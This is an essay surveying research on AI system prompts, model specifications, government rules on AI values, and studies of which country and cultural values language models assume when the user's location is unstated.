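In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined system prompts from 88 products to see whether the prompts work for or against users. They drew the prompts from public collections. Patsakis and colleagues used three of the same collections, so the two studies are not independent.

The researchers judged individual passages on eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user control, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness and neutrality. On each dimension, a passage could be protective, such as "NEVER lie or make things up", or problematic, such as an instruction to work a user's personal information subtly into replies without explaining it. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had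 to agree to label a passage problematic.

The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the description of the final dataset gives 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. Of these, 2,346 labels are protective and 74 are problematic. All but one of the 88 products (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, and 34 (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. Only 21 had protective instructions on all eight dimensions.

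Lin and colleagues report that the average number of protective instructions per prompt rose from 15 to 38 between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000. Protective instructions therefore became slightly less dense, which is consistent with prompts filling up with material about tools.

Anthropic's products did best, averaging 62 protective labels each. An Anthropic model proposed the passages, so that step is worth repeating with another company's model. The human reviewers could reject its suggestions and add their own, which limits any bias toward Anthropic but may not remove it.

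Safety can take up only 5% of the words while 98.9% of products protect their users, because Patsakis and colleagues counted words and Lin and colleagues counted products with at least one relevant passage. In a 1,000-word prompt, for example, 950 words might explain how to edit files, 40 might tell the model not to invent facts and 10 might tell it to deny being an AI. By word count, this prompt is almost entirely about tools. Lin and colleagues would count it as a product with both a protective and a problematic instruction.

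The categories differ too. Lin and colleagues left out instructions that define a product's basic function, which make up much of what Patsakis and colleagues counted as tools. Lin and colleagues also interpreted protection more broadly, so a warning to check a command before running it would count as protective, although the word-counting program would probably classify it under tools.

Neither team coded cultural assumptions. An instruction to write dates with the month first would count as formatting in one study and get no label in the other. Fairness and neutrality come closest to covering such assumptions, but Lin and colleagues count an instruction to stay "polite and neutral" as protective without considering whose standards of politeness and neutrality apply. They tie each dimension to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a respectable foundation for the audit, but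 annotators can't use it to decide whether bluntness is rude.

Someone could adapt their procedure to culture by asking whether each line assumes a particular country, standard of manners or ranking of values. The annotators would need to come from several countries. They could no longer be required to agree unanimously, because the audit should find lines that seem neutral to an American but peculiar to an Indonesian.

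### When the rules do not settle the answer

Even a long specification leaves some cases open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases systematically. They started with 3,307 values that other researchers had observed in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two, including versions in which the user already leaned towards one. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

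Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and an automated step placed each model's answer on that scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more, and treated 1.5 as high. The standard deviation would be 1.5 if, for example, six models scored 5 and the other six scored 2.

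At least one pair of models disagreed substantially on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to create conflict, so these numbers do not describe ordinary use. Not every disagreement reveals a gap in a specification. Claude and Grok, for example, may answer differently because their developers want different things.

The comparison among five OpenAI models is more informative, since OpenAI meant all of them to follow the same document. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, itself one of the five models tested, decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no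 acceptable answer. Hard requests could also cause more mistakes, but the researchers did find principles that contradicted each other when they read individual cases.

The AI judges often disagreed as well. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change for religious reasons, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy.

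Both readings of the rule are defensible, and a family's religion is at stake in the choice between them. OpenAI's text alone did not settle which reading to use, so the model interpreted the rule when it answered, and the judge interpreted it again when it graded. If a company trains on such grades, the judge's interpretation becomes part of the product even though no one wrote it down.

Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both broke the rule to be objective, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that no truly neutral answer exists. Developers have since replaced all twelve models, so the exact rates are out of date. More capable models may apply a clear rule more reliably, but when a rule has two reasonable readings, being more capable won't be enough to determine which one OpenAI intended.

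### Values that governments write in

The US government also sets some of these rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

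The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It names no comparable dogma from the political right. Supporters may say that it targets the distortions that had actually occurred. Even so, the list comes from an American political debate, and a Brazilian or Indian government would draw up a different one.

The order applies only to federal purchases, but it could affect other users if companies find it easier to maintain a single model. Companies can show their neutrality by disclosing a system prompt, specification or test results, which gives documents such as the Model Spec a new role. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a document describing the model or its data, and a way to report problems.

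The European Union's AI Act deals with place more directly. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflects the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A company could not simply train a hiring system on American CVs and sell it in Portugal. But Article 10 concerns the data for training and testing, so it does not directly govern a system prompt, and most everyday chatbot conversations fall outside the high-risk category. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

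China is the most explicit about values. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex and other characteristics. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned such requirements into a test with pass marks. Companies keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, culture, customs and history, so a company cannot pass by having its model avoid the subject of China.

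This leads to direct conflicts between rulebooks. OpenAI gives a question about Tiananmen Square as an example. Its preferred answer describes the protests, the massacre and the censorship that followed, and declining to answer violates its rules. A company offering that answer to the public in Beijing would take a serious legal risk.

### From text to behaviour

A model may not follow its instructions. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a revision and cannot cover every situation, and a model sometimes learns the right answers for the wrong reasons and then makes mistakes in unfamiliar cases. The Model Spec also describes only the model, whereas people use a product that may include memory, custom instructions and other features. Patsakis and colleagues measured differences between system prompts but leave open whether those differences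 change what products do.

An instruction can even be a sign of the opposite behaviour. Developers rarely forbid something their model never does, so a line against flattery suggests that the model was inclined to flatter. The line alone doesn't show whether the model still flatters users.

A prompt that mentions no country is just as hard to interpret. The chatbot may always ask where the user is, or it may tell everyone to call 911, because training could produce either habit. The Spanish insurer that adds "Our customers are in Spain" cannot tell from the wording whether the line will work. To find out, it would have to ask the chatbot for the emergency number many times, with and without the line, and compare the answers.

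## Experiments that leave the user's country unstated

Researchers have turned the Spanish insurer's check into a standard experiment. They write a question whose answer varies by country, remove every clue to the user's country except the language, and record which country the model answers for. A model that correctly gives Spain's emergency number as 112 may still answer 911 to someone who asks in Spanish without naming a country. Many cultural benchmarks name the country in each question, so they can't show which country a model assumes when none is named.

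### Measuring the American default

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA, a benchmark of factual defaults. Its 44 questions cover topics such as the retirement age, household electric plugs and whether drivers may turn right on a red light. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 locales, counting Switzerland once for French and once for German, which gave 2,156 answers in total. The translators had to keep each question ambiguous about the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset".

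The researchers put the questions to 32 models with no further instructions. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which countries' answers each response contained. When people checked 80 of its decisions, they agreed with 92%.

Simply counting American answers would mislead, because some of them are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, for instance. The measure therefore subtracts the overlap:

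US bias = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the observed share of questions on which the response includes the US answer. P_exp is the expected share, which is the fraction of the language's locales where the US answer is correct, averaged over all the questions. The researchers calculated the difference for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results.

Suppose 911 is the right number in 8 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. The expected share for that question is then 0.4. A model that answers "911" has an observed share of 1, so the question contributes 0.6 to its bias. A model that answers "112" has an observed share of 0, so the question contributes −0.4.

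Across all the models, 50% of responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%. The average bias was therefore 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. Bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

A bias of 0.24 does not mean that 24% of the answers were wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues separated four ways in which American material entered a response:

| Type | Share of responses | Example |
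|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer appears beside the right local one | 17.5% | A Korean question about "my" dialling code gets the codes for Korea, the US and Japan |
| Selection: of several valid local answers, the model prefers the one that matches the US | 8.7% | "911" in reply to a question in Spanish |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French question about "the constitution" gets the US Constitution of 1787 |
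| Framing: the response uses the US as a point of comparison | 1.4% | An explanation of Spanish verb forms adds English ones for comparison |

Erasure is clearly a failure. Intrusion, which makes up about half of the total, is often much milder. The Korean reply opens with the caveat that the code depends on the user's location, and it lists Korea first. A careful assistant might well answer that way. The strongest criticism of the reply is that its list includes the United States but not Vietnam.

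The formula also penalises long answers. A reply listing the emergency number of every Spanish-speaking country would include 911, so it would add as much to the bias score as a bare "911". A reply with no concrete answer cannot include the American one. The judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses, and models that gave usable answers less often tended to score lower. A score near zero may therefore mean that a model adapts well or that it seldom gives a usable answer. When the researchers excluded responses with no usable answer, the models' ranking changed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.81). They report no equivalent score for France or China, which would have helped show whether models single out the United States or tend to mention any large country.

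The bias was 0.30 for questions about the state and country and 0.05 for questions about law. But the law category contains only three questions, about jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray, while questions about the drinking age and parental leave fall under "state and country". The low law score is therefore little reason to trust a model's legal defaults.

### Which country a language stands for

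When a prompt contains no other sign of the user's country, its language is the model's main clue. The language affects more than the answer's vocabulary. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), an AI judge could usually match an answer to the culture of its original language, even after the answer was translated into English. The result doesn't show which country a model assumes when many countries share a language.

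To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's observed share of the matching answers by its expected share. Models favour a country if the result is above 1 and neglect it if the result is below 1. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France and neglected Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even in English, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa got less than their expected share.

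Countries with more speakers generally scored higher. A tenfold increase in speakers went with a rise of about 0.19 in the score, and the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", which is a strong phrase when more than half the variation is unexplained. The Congo, for example, has tens of millions of French speakers and still scored poorly. The amount of text people in each country publish online may matter more, though the study did not test this.

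Assuming the wrong country matters more when a question is about rights or benefits. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about law and public administration, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They wrote each prompt in both English and Mandarin Chinese and named no countries, laws or agencies. Four American and three Chinese models answered every prompt under three system prompts, which produced 2,520 answers.

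A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer relied on, without knowing which model had written it. A second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them. Wang and Suresh did not use an AI judge because it might share the assumptions they were trying to measure.

All seven models defaulted to China more often when the prompt was in Chinese and to the United States more often when it was in English. The developer's home country mattered much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never relied on American rules when answering prompts in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never relied on Chinese rules when answering prompts in English.

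The apparent conflict with LocQA, where American answers kept turning up in other languages, may come from how the two studies counted answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any response that included the US answer, whereas Wang and Suresh recorded the country whose rules the answer mainly used. Both results can hold if, outside English, the United States appears more often as an extra item than as the basis of the answer. Chinese may also be unusual because it has an enormous legal literature. Models might fall back on American law more often in a language with less legal text online.

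For migrants, a model that infers the user's country from their language can be as bad as one that assumes everyone is American. A nurse in California who asks in Chinese about overtime needs Californian law, but such a model will probably describe China's. Wang and Suresh have migrants in mind, along with international students and people who grew up speaking a family language abroad.

### What happens when the model may give only one answer

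The system prompt also affected the results. Wang and Suresh tested the models with no system prompt, with one telling the model to be helpful, direct and concise, and with one telling it to give only its "single best response". Neither prompt mentioned a country. The table pools all seven models, using counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | General answer |
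|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Direct and concise | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| One answer only | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When instructed to give only one answer, models used American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese responses. In English, the instruction roughly tripled the use of American rules, because models stopped comparing countries and chose one. It had little effect in Chinese, where about half the answers already assumed China and most of the others stayed general.

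Asking for a direct, concise answer had a smaller effect. It left the share of American answers in English almost unchanged, but models compared countries less often and gave more general answers. A general answer avoids misleading a Canadian about whose law applies but doesn't explain how to claim unemployment benefit.

In this experiment, a system prompt line like "give one clear answer" had more effect on which country's law English-speaking users received than anything else the researchers varied. A developer might add such a line only to save readers time. Someone checking system prompts for cultural assumptions would probably classify it as a style instruction, because it contains no reference to a country or to values.

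Wang and Suresh acknowledge that their prompts are bare noun phrases, while real users often add details or reply to follow-up questions. They also note that the English and Chinese versions may differ in more than language, because translation changes the wording and providers may add hidden instructions. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of language, or show whether it comes from the original training text, later human feedback or something the provider added. They tested only seven models in two languages and did not observe any users.

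### Japan, and the effect of further training

The American default looks different when the question is about culture in general. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves.

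The models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. The share of questions for which they did so ranged from 43% for Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Among countries where the language is not official, Japan was mentioned most, about 13,300 times, compared with 9,500 for the United States. This count overstates Japan's lead because it leaves out American examples given in English and Japanese examples given in Japanese. When both languages are excluded entirely, Japan still leads, by about 10,400 mentions to 8,800.

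The models do favor Japan, but only as an example. Someone who asks about traditional dances and gets an answer about Japan has no reason to think the model assumed they were Japanese. The prompt also required the models to name a place, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would bring up Japan unasked. Models can also mention a country often and still describe it inaccurately. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that models advising Japanese users relied on an old stereotype of a hierarchical, group-minded society that no longer fits Japanese survey answers.

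Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training these favourites emerge. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in English and scored how evenly the answers were spread across countries. The score is 1 if every country appears equally often and falls towards 0 as a few dominate. It was lower after tuning in seven of the eight pairs. Mistral-7B, for example, named 160 countries after tuning, up from 91, but its answers were spread less evenly among them, and its score dropped from 0.81 to 0.63.

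OLMo is an open model whose developers also publish intermediate stages, so the researchers could see more precisely when the drop occurred in four versions of it. Most of the drop came when the developers trained the model on sample requests and replies. Later training on preferences and other signals reversed little of it.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found something similar with factual questions. They gave base and tuned models the same three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the base models would understand the format. Instruction tuning raised the US bias in every model family they compared, but it reduced the inequality between countries that share a language. Larger models were more biased than smaller ones.

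The researchers attribute the increase in US bias to tuned models listing more answers in order to be helpful, and tending to add the American one. The models whose lists grew most showed the largest increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95), but part of that comes from the formula, since a longer list has more chances to include the US answer. The evenness score doesn't have this problem, because it fell even where the models named more countries. Its weakness is that the researchers had to reword the questions as unfinished sentences so that base models could complete them, and tuned models may respond differently to that format.

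These two comparisons have different flaws but similar results, so instruction tuning probably makes models favour a few countries more strongly. Neither team examined the training examples, so we don't yet know whether the cause is contractors writing model replies such as "Call 911".

Models still give some American answers when the prompt names another country. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added labels such as "Locale: Mexico", American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in the more accurate models. That share can rise even as the number of American answers falls. For example, a weak model might make 100 mistakes, 20 of them American (20%), while a stronger one makes 40, 16 of them American (40%).

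### Manners and metaphors

The same design works for manners, although the right answer is harder to establish. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,261 situations built from an online guide to customs in 75 countries. They raise questions such as whether a host should open a wrapped birthday present as soon as a guest hands it over. According to the guide, Indonesian hosts usually wait. The researchers tested three mid-sized open models, both by offering two options and by letting them write advice freely.

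When the user's country was unstated, the models' written advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Arif and colleagues also measured how much naming each country changed the models' internal state just before they answered. Naming the United States changed it least, which suggests that the models had already been treating the question as American.

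All the questions were in English, so this may be another case of models using language as a proxy for location. The same models might recommend different manners if someone asked in Indonesian.

The models did better at choosing good advice than at writing it:

| | Two options | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| No country given | 69.9–77.8% | 40.4–51.9% |
| Country named | 75.6–87.3% | 58.2–74.5% |

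Some of this gap comes from the format, since guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. The options also name a custom that the model might not have mentioned otherwise. But chatbot users don't supply a list of possible answers, so a company that tests its product with multiple-choice questions is likely to overestimate how well the product will advise them.

Even when a model has learned a local custom, a false claim in the prompt easily overrides it. Arif and colleagues wrote prompts that named the country and then stated a false custom, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Only 16% to 43% of the written answers still followed the documented custom. When the prompt attributed the false claim to a guide to local customs, the share fell to between 5% and 7.5%. A travel assistant that searches the web could therefore repeat a false claim from a web page even if it would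 otherwise have answered correctly. Further training on examples that corrected such claims raised the share of answers that followed the documented custom to between 85% and 93%, but the models then followed true statements about customs slightly less often.

Results for creative writing are more mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts. The prompts either requested metaphors grounded in American, Japanese, Chinese, Indian or Brazilian culture or named no culture. The researchers collected 20 metaphors for each concept under each of these six conditions, 600 in all. They then used another program to convert each metaphor into a long list of numbers, from which they calculated how similar the metaphors were in meaning.

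The metaphors written without a named culture were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones for both time and death. For death, they were also closer to the American ones than to the Chinese ones. For family, they did not lean significantly toward any country. For freedom, they were closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones, but closer still to the Brazilian ones. For success, they were closer to the Japanese ones.

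Of the 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another country and 12 showed no clear difference. With that many comparisons, one or two could reach significance by chance. The results for freedom and success are the weakest, while those for death are much firmer.

However, the "American" metaphors in this comparison were the model's own imitations of American writing, so the study shows which of the model's imitations its default output resembles. Some of these imitations had little variety. In 17 of 20 attempts at an Indian metaphor about death, the model described a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky. The image comes from a school of Hindu philosophy, but no group of Indian writers would use it that often.

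### Clues that models notice but do not use

Real conversations often contain hints about where the user lives. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) adds such hints gradually. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac or gives a telephone number in the French format. The user then shows the model a picture and asks for the temperature. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The study covers ten countries and also tests distance, speed, room size and price.

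When the researchers asked directly where the user came from, the best models answered correctly about 80% of the time after a single hint and almost always after two. Yet they chose the right unit much less often. A model could identify the user as French and recall that France uses Celsius, but still not use Celsius in its answer. Telling the model to identify the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the larger models, but smaller ones still struggled.

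With no hints about the user's country, the models made assumptions that did not match any real country. Most declined to guess the user's background, and those that guessed chose the United States most often. The models generally gave prices in US dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use in daily life. Their defaults therefore do not reflect one fixed picture of an American user, and a company that corrects the currency may still have to correct the emergency number separately.

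Units are an easy case because a country's convention settles the answer, whereas health advice depends on what the patient wants. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 simulated patients from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. Each accepts some of their community's customs and rejects others, and reveals this over 18 conversations. For example, one might leave medical decisions to older relatives, while another insists on deciding alone. The models then answered 52 questions from health forums, and an AI judge checked whether the answers took the patient's preferences into account.

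OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 51.7% of the criteria for customs that patients rejected, but only 6.5% of those for customs they followed. The earlier conversations contributed little to the higher score, because the model scored 47.3% without seeing them. Its usual advice already suited people who did not follow the customs. Even when the researchers stated the patient's preferences outright, GPT-5.2 met only 22.2% of the criteria for customs the patient followed.

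These scores may be too harsh. A good answer about a rash does not need to mention grandparents, even if the patient respects their opinion. GPT-5.2 also helped to write the conversations, wrote the criteria and graded the answers, including its own. Human annotators agreed with its grades on only 62% to 64% of a sample, and with each other on 74%. The lists of models in the description and the results also differ, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one and DeepSeek-R1 in the other. I would therefore not rely on the exact rates, but the gap between 51.7% and 6.5% is too large to dismiss.

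Worry about stereotyping is a reason to distrust national averages, but not to ignore what a particular patient has already said about who makes decisions in the family.

### From a wrong assumption to a harmed user

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that models assume a country when the user doesn't state one, and that they do so unevenly. They tell us much less about harm. For a wrong assumption to hurt someone, the user has to leave out the country, the product has to lack it or fail to use it, and the model has to guess wrongly. The user then has to believe the answer and act on it. The experiments mostly fix the first two conditions and measure the model's guess.

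None of these studies estimated how often real users leave out their country when the answer depends on it. Most also tested models outside a finished product. An app that already knows the user's country could avoid many errors, while a system prompt that demands short answers could cause more. The rates in these studies are therefore not error rates for ChatGPT or any other app.

The scoring does not reflect the stakes either. In LocQA, an unnecessary remark about American stop signs counts as much as the wrong emergency number. Neither LocQA nor the study by Wang and Suresh has a separate category for asking the user for the country, which is one of the four ways a company can handle a missing fact. The results therefore don't show how often models asked, although Wang and Suresh recommend asking.

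There are some reports of real errors. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 article in *CanadianSME*, a small-business magazine, about accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. The article confirms that such mistakes reach people with real tax returns, but it doesn't show how many. These were also the lucky cases, because someone who knew Canadian tax law checked the answer.

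## Experiments with value surveys and country instructions

Researchers who study value defaults compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. They use this comparison because nobody can look up whether a man of 28 should take a job abroad or stay near his ageing parents, the way an accountant can check an answer about Canadian tax law.

### From ten answers to a point on a map

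Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) introduced the most widely copied version of this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover topics such as happiness, trust, religion and abortion. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and to reply only with a number or a listed option. For all but the oldest model, they averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt.

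To place a model on the map, researchers turn each answer into a number and standardise it:

z = (answer − human mean) / human standard deviation

They multiply the ten z-scores by fixed weights and add them up, once for each axis. The weights come from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. After a final rescaling, the model has two coordinates, as every country does, and its distance from a country is the straight line between them:

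d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

When the prompt named no country, all five models gave survey answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Tao and colleagues then tested the country instruction by telling each model that it was an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. An earlier team had tried the instruction on GPT-3 for five countries, with poor results. In the new study, it reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the countries' survey results from 2.42 to 1.57. The instruction brought the answers closer to 71% of the countries for GPT-4o, 78% for GPT-4 and 81% for GPT-4 Turbo.

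The effect varied widely between countries around this average. With the country instruction, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. By this measure, a Finnish company that told the model its users were Finns would have made an almost perfect match much worse. The match also got worse for Switzerland and Taiwan.

The basic result holds for other developers' models. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five. For the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, it fell from 3.15 to 1.78.

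### What the instruction did to GPT-5

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used Hofstede's questionnaire instead. They surveyed eight models 50 times each, asking them to answer first as "an average person" and then as an average person from each of six countries. They calculated scores on the six cultural dimensions from the answers and measured the distance from each country by adding up the differences from its published scores. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. The table shows GPT-5's distance from each country with and without that country named in the prompt.

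| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 187.4 | 127.8 | −32% |
| China | 237.3 | 181.4 | −24% |
| France | 205.3 | 158.6 | −23% |
| United States | 87.1 | 82.8 | −5% |
| Japan | 255.1 | 252.6 | −1% |
| Iran | 201.6 | 202.7 | +1% |

Over the six countries together, the distance fell by 14.3%. (The paper gives 16.7%, because it divides by the later total instead of the earlier one.)

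GPT-5's answers changed a great deal when it was told to answer as a Japanese person, but many of the changes were too large. Hofstede's individualism scores put the United States 45 points above Japan, while GPT-5's answers as an American and as a Japanese person were 92 points apart. The gap between the United States and India was 79 points in GPT-5's answers and 43 in Hofstede's scores. Japan has one of the highest "masculinity" scores in the world, but naming it lowered GPT-5's score from 68 to 22. These errors cancelled out a large improvement on uncertainty avoidance.

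GPT-5's answers look like the caricature that critics of country labels fear. When instructed to answer as an Indian, Iranian, Chinese or Japanese respondent, it scored very high on power distance and very low on individualism and indulgence, as if the four countries shared one Eastern culture. Its scores were closer to China's when it answered as an Iranian (a distance of 84) than when it answered as a Chinese respondent (181). When it answered as a French respondent, its scores were 159 from France's but only 75 from those of the United States. The other seven models, given the same French instruction, also answered more like Americans than like the French.

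An exaggerated answer can still be an improvement, as it was for India and China. The constants that Luther and Brown chose for Hofstede's formulas also affect the totals, but not the gaps between GPT-5's American and Japanese answers.

A Chinese developer does not guarantee Chinese values. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI, with prompts in English and Chinese. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every combination of language and country instruction. Across all six models, the average distance from China was:

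| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 225 |
| Chinese, no country | 191 |
| Chinese, "from China" | 177 |
| English, "from China" | 158 |

Saying "from China" in an English prompt worked better than writing the prompt in Chinese or doing both. Naming the United States in an English prompt slightly increased the already small distance from the United States. The two papers use different constants, so their distances are not comparable.

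### Familiar contrasts and unfamiliar customs

Models make the opposite mistake with everyday manners and treat countries as more similar than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, many of them students, rated 15 behaviours in each of ten situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then estimated each society's average ratings.

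The models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at judging which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. None reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic.

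Models may learn and overstate the contrasts that people write about most, such as individualist America versus collectivist Asia, but learn little about customs that people rarely write down. Neither research team tested this explanation, but it would account for both results.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the researchers compared the answers with the real survey results, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 in similarity. The models' default answers on these questions therefore resemble their estimates of American responses more closely than Americans' actual responses.

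### Four ways to mention a country

The wording of the instruction matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of it in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. They measured how far each answer was from the distribution of local people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each version came than an English prompt with no country, which scored between 0.31 and 0.37. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

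| Prompt, in the local language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the country prompts all had nearly the same effect. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, while "I am from Egypt", the prompt a real user would be most likely to write, reduced it by 2%. The smaller reduction isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions being Egyptian and asks whether divorce is acceptable has not asked what most Egyptians think.

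The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, did not reproduce the unusually high trust that people in China report. The gains also varied by country, with Jordan near the top and Britain, Canada and the United States near the bottom. When the models were asked to predict local opinion, the answers from all four general models moved closer to it, while those from Jais, a smaller model built for Arabic, moved further away.

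A model that gives only one answer to a survey question can't match the spread of answers in a country where people disagree. If 62% of people choose one of two options and 38% choose the other, a model that picks the majority answer still has a distance of 0.38. Part of the remaining distance therefore comes from disagreement among the respondents, and rewording the country instruction can't remove it.

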